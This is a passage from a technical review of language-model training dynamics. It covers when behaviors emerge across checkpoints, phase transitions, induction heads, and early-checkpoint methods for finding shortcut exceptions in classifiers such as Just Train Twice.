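Suppose, for example, that a small model and a large model both score 10% on translation after 10 billion tokens, and that the small model eventually peaks at 20% and the large one at 90%. If the threshold is half of each model's best score, translation has already emerged in the small model but not in the large one, although their scores are identical. With a fixed threshold of 50%, it has emerged in neither, and only the large model will ever pass. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* similarly explains that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early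 without any meaningful ability to do the task.

"Early" therefore has to mean early to reach a stated level of competence. When a task reaches that level is fairly consistent across models, but when it improves most is much less consistent. The researchers suggest that reaching a fixed threshold marks roughly when a circuit for the task forms. That is plausible, but their comparison of emergence times doesn't test it.

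Behavior B and confounder C need different thresholds because C can affect a measurement even before C passes its threshold. A high fixed threshold suits B because the model must be able to do B. For C, the researcher needs to know when it starts to develop, but the published order shows only when models become reliable at tasks.

A model can also pass a threshold and later fall back. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models from the Olmo 3 and Apertus families that switch between behaviors during training, such as repeating memorized patterns and following the examples in the prompt. An Olmo 3 32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalized better than one at 4.9 trillion. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a small GPT-2 model improved early in training on one of 67 grammatical tests and then gradually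 got worse. Requiring three checkpoints in a row above the threshold guards against brief crossings, and agreement between models stayed high under that rule.

### From word frequency to longer sequences

Language models learn broad statistical habits in a more consistent order than particular skills. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram model predicts each word from its overall frequency alone, while a 5-gram model uses the previous four words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares n-gram predictions with those of 1,418 language model checkpoints on words in natural sentences.

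The language models' predictions first came to resemble those of a unigram model, then those of n-gram models with progressively larger n, up to 5. As they became more like the predictions of models with larger n, they became less like those of models with smaller n. This happened in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in two other architectures (Mamba and RWKV), and with two training datasets.

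Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar a word's meaning was to its context. They found three phases. The weight on word frequency rose sharply in the first phase and fell in the second as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and both weights began to level off in the third. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. They explained less later in training, but always at least half after the earliest steps.

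The timing was less consistent than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller. Counting tokens instead of steps did not make the timing more consistent. The models trained on the other dataset generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they processed about 0.5 million tokens per step and Pythia processed about 2 million.

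This is strong evidence that models learn behaviors in a shared order, and it fits the tendency of networks to learn simple functions first. But it has limited use for isolating a mechanism, because different circuits could produce the same resemblance to n-grams. The early behaviors also persist, since even late in training the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justified.

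### Grammar and meaning

An older claim is that models learn syntax before facts about the world. *Probing Across Time* (2021) reproduced the training of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, and tested many checkpoints. According to the summary in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022), RoBERTa did well on linguistic tests from early in training and learned factual and commonsense knowledge later. Researchers agreed less about whether models learn syntax before meaning. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) found that ALBERT, a related model, learned both at the same time.

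Newer models also learn much of their grammar early. In *CxMP* (2026), OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved roughly 80% of a standard set of grammatical contrasts by about 50 billion training tokens and gained only one or two percentage points after that.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues reported in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) that models master word forms before word meanings. To test word forms, they compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". Pythia models began to learn the correct forms by about 100 million tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion. To track meaning, they measured how closely a word's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model, matched its embedding in the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well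 after 1 billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion.

The two measures are not comparable, because one shows whether the model gets something right and the other shows whether its vectors have stopped changing. A model could use a word correctly long before its vector settles. In Olmo 3 the vectors leveled off at about 2 trillion tokens, some 20 times later than in Pythia, but in both cases this was roughly a third of the way through training. The point at which vectors settle may therefore partly reflect the training schedule, and it is weak evidence that models learn meaning late.

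Using the same kind of test for every property can produce a different order. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained linear probes on OLMo 2 1B checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Linear probes are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones at step 1,000 and positive sentences from negative ones at step 2,000, but could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones until step 6,000.

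The sentences in each moral pair differed by one word that revealed the moral difference, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs in which the moral difference depended on several words together, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The average onset for these pairs moved to step 5,000. The result for the single-word pairs therefore mostly reflects how quickly the model learns to separate certain words. Syntax and meaning are too broad to have single emergence times, so a researcher needs to compare the specific tests that an experiment will use.

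### How training data can remove a stage

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the data directly. They studied questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model can answer by comparing the areas, choosing the country it has seen more often in training, or always choosing the country in a certain position in the question. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to find which of these strategies best predicted the model's answers.

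They trained models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with different amounts of solved comparisons:

- With none, or with 0.01%, the models first relied on frequency, then on position, and never learned to compare areas.
- With 0.1%, they went through the same two stages and began to use the areas at around step 2,500.
- With 1%, they went straight from frequency to area, with no position stage.

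The frequency stage came first in every case and peaked at around step 200, but it was much weaker when the natural text was sampled so that countries appeared about equally often. OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained without the added comparisons, showed the same order, although some stages were missing for some tasks and model sizes. The order was therefore stable, but a model that skipped the position habit would have no checkpoint suitable for studying it.

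Rearranging the same data seems to have a smaller effect. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on texts sorted by properties such as word frequency or the age at which people typically learn the words. They identified training phases from statistics of the weights. Sorting changed how long the models spent in each phase but not the order of the phases. Since these phases describe weights and not behaviors, the order in which the models learned behaviors could still have changed.

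### Training the same model again

Each model in the 91-task study was trained only once, so some of the differences between models are due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chance by training Pythia models again with new random seeds, which changed the starting weights and how the training data was grouped into batches. Including the original runs, they had ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

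Average performance improved similarly across seeds, mostly after step 1,000. The phases in the weight statistics also came in the same order in nearly all runs. The first change of phase came at step 2,000 in every run of the 160-million-parameter model. The 410-million-parameter model was much less consistent. Two of its runs were unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss. Even without them, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps.

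Models with similar average scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement between runs with different random seeds was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. Two runs can therefore have stable average scores without having learned the same individual behaviors.

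*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these runs to measure when individual capabilities emerge. In one test, the prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model had to predict the 9 that comes next. This capability emerged at very different training steps in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. At both 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs acquired it, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. Emergence times also varied between different prompts for the same task.

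*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in models trained on addition. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalized well to longer problems and one that did poorly. So a behavior present in one run could be missing from another run of the same model.

Training runs can learn behaviors at different times but in the same order, since a slow run could be slow at everything. But Baherwani and colleagues saw the order change in an artificial task. They trained a small transformer to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. It learned the outputs abruptly, one after another, in an order that varied with the seed. The outputs were about equally hard, so the data did little to determine which one the network learned first. A stable order probably requires a clear difference in difficulty, such as the one between copying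 and multistep arithmetic.

### Choosing a checkpoint from another model's timing

If a sweep of one model's checkpoints shows that behavior B emerges well before behavior C, a researcher can reasonably expect the same order in a similar model. They can then test a few of the second model's checkpoints around the point where B emerges instead of running a full sweep. This works best when B and C are far apart in the order and the researcher uses the same tests and fixed thresholds in both models.

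Copying the step number or token count from one model to the other is much riskier. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed three abilities in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. At the first checkpoint tested, both models could copy a label that appeared repeatedly in the prompt. The second ability was giving no label when each one appeared only once, and the third was retrieving the correct label by its class. The 7B model already had the second ability at 42 billion tokens and acquired the third by 630 billion. The 1B model acquired the second somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens and never acquired the third. At 42 billion tokens, the larger model would therefore have two of the abilities but the smaller only one.

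Other behaviors are better reference points than token counts. If a new model can copy and form plurals but can't yet translate, the researcher knows roughly how far it is through the shared order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes a related use: checking during training whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule.

The shared order does not show where an untested behavior belongs. Nearly all of the 91 tasks have short, unambiguous answers, and the researchers kept the tasks simple enough for models of about 1 billion parameters to learn eventually. The results therefore give little basis for predicting, for example, when a model will learn to track what each character in a story believes.

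The researchers predicted the learning curves of 26 composite tasks without using those tasks' own scores from training. They used the curves of other tasks that the same model represented similarly internally. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks, however, the average error in predicted accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. The method also requires examples that the model already answers correctly, because the researchers extract the task's internal representation from them. It could reduce the testing needed for a new combination of familiar skills, but a researcher would still need a sweep to place an unfamiliar kind of behavior.

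## Whether sudden transitions leave a usable gap between behaviors

Even if behavior B always emerges before confounder C, a researcher still needs a saved checkpoint at which B works and C has not begun to interfere. In the linear network, two patterns of similar strength had no clean checkpoint between them because the network started learning one before it had finished learning the other. Abrupt learning should help, because if each behavior appeared within a few hundred steps, even a short interval between them could be clean.

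### Loss, scores and internal structure

A phase transition in training is a change that is abrupt relative to the length of the run. Researchers use the term for a drop in the loss, a jump in a task score, or a change in internal structure, such as attention heads taking on a new role. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioral and internal transitions need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt, so a score can jump while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

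To date a transition in any of these curves, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, choose the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measured quantity and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This compares the change just after t with the change just before it. The formula also picks out a step in a gently bending curve, so the researcher has to establish separately that the change was abrupt.

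### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, which, like RoBERTa, learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is "nests", for example, one head might attend to "ugly", the adjective modifying it, and another to "builds", the verb that takes it as an object.

The researchers measured this syntactic attention by choosing the best head for each type of relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right pair of words. They measured grammatical ability separately, by checking whether the model scored sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" higher than versions ending in "himself".

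In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then leveled off. Grammatical accuracy then began to rise sharply as the loss kept falling. A checkpoint from between the two rises would contain the attention pattern without most of the grammatical ability, but it would have to come from a window of fewer than 10,000 steps.

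The timing alone doesn't show that grammar depends on syntactic attention. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (sum of γ over grammatically related word pairs).

Here γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

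| Syntactic attention during training | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Penalizing the attention pattern throughout training reduced grammatical accuracy and removed its sharp rise. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, because rewarding the pattern raised the loss even more and left grammatical accuracy intact. The estimates are noisy, with standard errors of about 5 percentage points for the normal and penalized models at step 300,000. The penalized models stayed above chance, so some of the grammar tests don't require this attention pattern.

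If grammar does depend on syntactic attention, the attention will develop first. A researcher can then isolate only the attention, because no checkpoint will have the full grammatical ability without it.

Someone who can train their own model could penalize the confounder instead of looking for a checkpoint that lacks it. When syntactic attention was penalized in BERT, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, much earlier than in normal training, as the model learned to use more distant context instead. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps let syntactic attention develop sooner and more strongly than usual, but after a long enough penalty, it never rose sharply. A model trained without the confounder may therefore contain a substitute for it that neither the early checkpoint nor the normal final model has.

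### Induction heads and their precursors

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now carries the information "preceded by A".
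2. When A appears again, the induction head looks for a position that carries "preceded by A", attends to it, and copies the token there, which is B.

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers throughout training. Every model with more than one layer went through an early phase transition, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Induction heads formed during this period, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

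The circuit needs a previous-token head before it can copy, so one could look for a checkpoint that has this head but cannot yet copy. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found such checkpoints in three families of public models. Howe measured how strongly the best early-layer head attended to the previous token, and how much the model's loss fell when a random sequence was repeated. A model counted as able to copy when its loss fell by 2 nats, the unit of loss used throughout.

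| Models | Previous-token head present, copying below threshold | Copying above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 410M | 1.07 billion tokens | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |

These are the token counts of the checkpoints Howe tested, so they only bracket the transitions. Copying could have emerged in OLMo 2 anywhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens. The OLMo result is also later than Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) expected. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, they judged that the first OLMo checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition.

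Howe then trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The step at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the runs learned to copy almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), and it gave a median of 975 steps of warning. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected copying as it emerged.

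However, a previous-token head can be useful without an induction circuit. Howe built an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten models that could not learn to copy. All ten formed a previous-token head. Finding one at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the model will learn to copy, or that the head is doing the same job it will do later.

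### Why a missing behavior does not prove a missing mechanism

At the 1.07-billion-token checkpoint, Pythia would show almost no copying on a test, although half of the copying circuit is already present. A researcher who used that result to rule out interference from the circuit would be partly wrong.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden components of this kind in transformers trained on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and graph search. On several tasks the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell quickly. During the flat period, linear probes could already recover intermediate results, including the carry bit in addition, from the models' internal activity, and they did better than the same probes applied to an untrained network.

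To test whether the models used this information, the researchers removed the direction that each probe relied on. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The next input bit, another intermediate result, was also readable, but removing its direction affected only 32-bit addition, not 16-bit addition.

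The low starting losses show that these models had already mastered the task. The experiment is good evidence that the carry information matters after the transition, but it doesn't show that the information affected the outputs during the flat period, when the model may have computed the carry without yet being able to use it. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because, as with parity, partial solutions hardly help.

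A mechanism that doesn't yet affect a checkpoint's outputs may not matter if the researcher measures only those outputs. But it may still interfere with interpretability work, because patching or probing the internal activity could pick it up, and an intervention could connect it to the output in a way that never happens in the unmodified checkpoint.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found a similar lag in models trained on eight algorithmic tasks, where probes could extract the right answer from checkpoints that could not yet produce it. Before the models learned harder tasks, their internal activity on those tasks shrank to a few dimensions and then expanded again. In Pythia 2.8B, this change happened about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical deduction task, while easier tasks showed no such lag. The test had only 26 questions,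 and Billa notes that the measure detects a reorganization without identifying the circuit involved. The early change is a reason to look inside checkpoints from before the model learned the task, but it does not prove that they already contained a deduction mechanism.

Before treating C as absent, a researcher should therefore test for its known components as well as its behavior. A failed linear probe is some evidence that a component is missing, but the model could still encode the information in a form the probe can't detect. If C's mechanism is unknown, the checkpoint supports only the weaker claim that the model does not yet display C.

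### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

The loss of most language models falls smoothly after the early bump, but this doesn't rule out further phase transitions. Suppose a model learns ten skills, one every 1,000 steps, and each lowers the average loss by 0.1 within 100 steps. If we measure the loss every 1,000 steps, it falls by 0.1 each time. If the model learned hundreds of skills at overlapping times, the curve would look smooth even if we measured the loss much more often.

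Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding these transitions without choosing the skills in advance. It separates the loss both by example and by direction of movement in weight space:

1. At regular points in training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any that earlier checkpoints already supplied.
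2. For each example, estimate how much of the change in loss between checkpoints came from movement in each direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved, plus a correction for curvature. A slope of −2 and a movement of 0.05 would give a change of about −0.1.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example in each direction, then group examples with similar curves.

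They tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, with measurements every 20 steps. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the examples that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With the new method, they made up 97% of the best group. Part of this gain could come from having more groups to choose from, since the method groups the examples separately for every direction. But even within the top two directions, one group had 90% carrying examples.

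Of the groups, 35.5% had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had leveled off. Grouping by ordinary loss found no such groups. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method also found groups with a recognizable grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results suggest that usable gaps may exist in parts of training where the loss doesn't show them. They don't yet show that each group has its own circuit, which would require intervening on the direction or on the components it affects. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only small models, and say that checkpoints for larger models would likely be farther apart, which would weaken the signal. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 50 times farther apart than their measurements.

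Some learning is gradual even when researchers track a specific property. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models' representations of numbers developed smoothly from the start of pretraining, unlike the sudden change that accompanies delayed generalization in modular addition. In Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo 2 experiments, probes for sentiment and for single morally loaded words improved sharply, but probes for grammar and for moral differences spread over several words improved gradually. When learning is gradual, more frequent checkpoints show the overlap between two behaviors in more detail but don't remove it.

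### Jumps that come from the metric

An apparent phase transition can also be an artifact of scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes it, a pass-or-fail metric can jump suddenly even when the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly.

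Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

If per-token accuracy p rises steadily, the score on multi-token answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. In a checkpoint sweep, the metric can also make two behaviors seem to emerge at different times even if the model's per-token accuracy is the same on both throughout training. A behavior with one-token answers would pass a 50% threshold at p = 0.50, and one with ten-token answers would pass it at about p = 0.93.

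Discontinuous scoring doesn't explain every sudden transition. Chen and colleagues replaced both of their BERT scores with continuous ones, and both rises remained abrupt. For attention, they used the weight on the correct word, whether or not it was the largest. For grammar, they used the correct sentence's share of the probability given to the pair of sentences. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the addition models still fell into separate groups. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of factual learning found sharp transitions in validation loss as model size and the training data mixture changed. The BERT result is the most relevant to checkpoints because Chen and colleagues followed individual models through training.

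Even when a transition is real, its measured timing depends on the metric. In Billa's experiments, the log-probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy was typically between 0 and 15% at that midpoint, so Billa reasonably did not count the task as learned. For excluding a confounder, however, the earlier point is the relevant one. If a confounder C reaches 50% accuracy at step 6,000, the same ratios would put the midpoint of its log-probability between steps 400 and 2,000. A checkpoint at step 4,000 might look free of C on an accuracy plot and still contain much of it.

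### How far apart checkpoints can be

Suppose a training team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Behavior B becomes reliable at step 5,300, and confounder C begins to develop at step 5,700. The model has B without C for 400 steps, but the team has no checkpoint from that interval. B is not yet reliable at step 5,000, and C has begun to develop by step 6,000. If the interval falls at random relative to the checkpoint schedule, it has a 40% chance of containing a checkpoint.

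In Howe's measurements of the public Pythia models, the induction score and the benefit from repetition both rise sharply between the same two checkpoints. From step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to step 1,000 (2.1 billion), the induction score rose from 0.019 to 0.93 and the benefit from repetition rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats. Aoyama and colleagues, who saved checkpoints more often in their own models, found that copying accuracy rose shortly after the induction heads formed. Pythia's checkpoints can separate the previous-token head from copying, but they are too far apart to show this shorter delay.

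Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate transitions look simultaneous. In normal BERT training, the ability to use contexts of different lengths seemed to improve all at once. With syntactic attention penalized, it improved in sequence, starting with the longest contexts. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether normal training had the same sequence, because the transition came when they were saving checkpoints less often. The public BERT runs they examined had even wider spacing, and both syntactic attention and grammatical ability had apparently already risen by step 20,000.

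A researcher planning a new run can use the expected gap to estimate how closely to space checkpoints. Across 80 of Howe's small-model runs, the early signal appeared a median of 84% of the way to the step where copying emerged. If copying emerges at step 1,000, the gap is about 160 steps. Checkpoints that double in spacing, like Pythia's first ones, would land in a gap of this proportion about one time in four. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would reliably land in it only if copying emerged after about step 6,400. The proportion may well differ for other behaviors and larger models.

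It also helps to know where to save the extra checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when induction heads begin to form:

tokens seen ≈ e^13.26 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38.

Batch size is the number of sequences per update, and context length is the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Howe still found almost no induction at step 512. The formula is accurate enough to show which part of training needs dense checkpoints, but a single checkpoint saved at the predicted step would have missed the transition.

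## When the confounder is learned first

If a model learns confounder C before behavior B and never loses C, no checkpoint contains B without C. But the early checkpoints contain C without B, and researchers have found some uses for them.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can label most of the training images correctly from the background alone, so the background is a shortcut feature.

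Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when such shortcuts do harm. They colored images of handwritten digits so that the color matched the digit in 99% of the training images, then tested networks on images where color and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit got 50% right, compared with 96% for a network trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the color instead, with the digit as the possible shortcut, got almost everything right. The correlation was equally strong both times, so the shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the target.

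The loss curves show the order of learning. When color was the shortcut, the loss on images with matching colors quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose, then started to fall. When the roles were reversed, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives related evidence from photographs. In a pretrained network, the background labels in Waterbirds aligned better with the directions that a network learns fastest than the bird labels did.

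*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this order in a simplified model. The network initially learns the shortcut faster if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If it agrees in 95% of examples, the shortcut has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the real feature to come first.

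Learning a shortcut first can also hold back the behavior that should come after it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which the label depends on whether two input bits are equal, while a third bit usually agrees with the label. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third bit first, and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. After the network has trained on enough examples that it would have learned the rule had there been no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't.

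The proof requires the share of exceptions in the data to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. If that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. No checkpoint would then contain the rule alone, but a researcher might isolate it by switching off the shortcut's neurons in a checkpoint that contains both.

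### Using an early model to find the exceptions

A model that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so its errors can help identify those examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an early checkpoint for this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for T epochs, or passes through the training data, and stop early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
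3. Train a second classifier on the same data, with each listed example repeated several times.

Learning from Failure trains its two networks simultaneously and deliberately biases the first. The first network's loss is (1 − p^q)/q instead of the usual −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network therefore keeps strengthening what it learned first, and the exceptions have little effect on it.

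The second network gives each image the weight

L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is the biased network's loss on the image and L_D is its own. An exception with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and a typical image with losses of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.09.

On the colored digits, this raised accuracy from 50% to 74%. When Nam and colleagues replaced the biased network with an ordinary one, accuracy stayed at 50%. The ordinary network had already learned part of the digit task, so its errors were less reliable for identifying the exceptions. Isolating a confounder is therefore difficult in the same way as isolating a behavior, because the model must have learned C but very little of B.

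Liu and colleagues compared the methods on two image and two text datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model must recognize blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, it must detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

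| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, which uses group labels in training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

However, the early model did not rely purely on the background. On Waterbirds, its list of errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. Waterbirds on water were also 2.4 times as common on the list as in the training data, even though the background gives the right answer for them. Since they are about 22% of the training data, they must have made up roughly half the list.

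Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because waterbirds of any kind are in the minority. The early model had probably learned to favor the more common label as well as to use the background. The extra images helped, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But an interpretability researcher who attributed all of this checkpoint's errors to the background would be wrong about half of them.

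### Choosing when to stop

The method depends on stopping the first model's training at the right time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and dropped with shorter or longer training. A model that trains for too long may fit the exceptions too, leaving none to list.

Liu and colleagues chose T and the other settings using a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure dropped further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. On Waterbirds, a validation set of just 119 labeled images was enough, although halving it reduced accuracy to 76%. Someone still had to know what the shortcut was to label the images.

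Some later work relies on group labels too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the best checkpoint for every method it compares, including methods that don't use the labels in training. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that results also depend strongly on how fully the first model captures the shortcut.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested both methods again. With the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 79.1% for Learning from Failure and 86.4% for Just Train Twice, close to the original results. When the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, both scored about 61%, because the early model had no exceptions to identify. Some newer methods need no group labels, even for choosing settings.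 One of these, DISC, reaches 88.7% on the standard version in a comparison in *SAGE* (2026).

A finished model may even be better for finding the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred each Waterbirds training image and checked whether a fully trained classifier changed its answer. The answer changed for about 70% of the exceptions, but only 7% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies typical images by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions are easier to change.

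This signal also needs no group labels. Rebalancing the training data with it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. These figures come from a single run on one dataset. In preliminary tests, the signal was weaker at earlier checkpoints.

All these methods produce a new classifier, which doesn't help someone who wants to understand the original one. The exceptions are more useful for that. A researcher can run an interpretability experiment on the finished model using only new images of waterbirds on land. If the model classifies them correctly, it can't be because of the background or because it memorized those images.

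### Memorization before modular addition

When the confounder is a shortcut, the network usually keeps it as training continues. In modular addition, by contrast, networks first memorize the training examples, then learn a general method, and finally lose most of what they memorized.

Addition modulo 113 wraps around like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

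The researchers then worked out the general method. For a given frequency k, the network carries out three steps:

1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that a becomes 2πka/113.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which has its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

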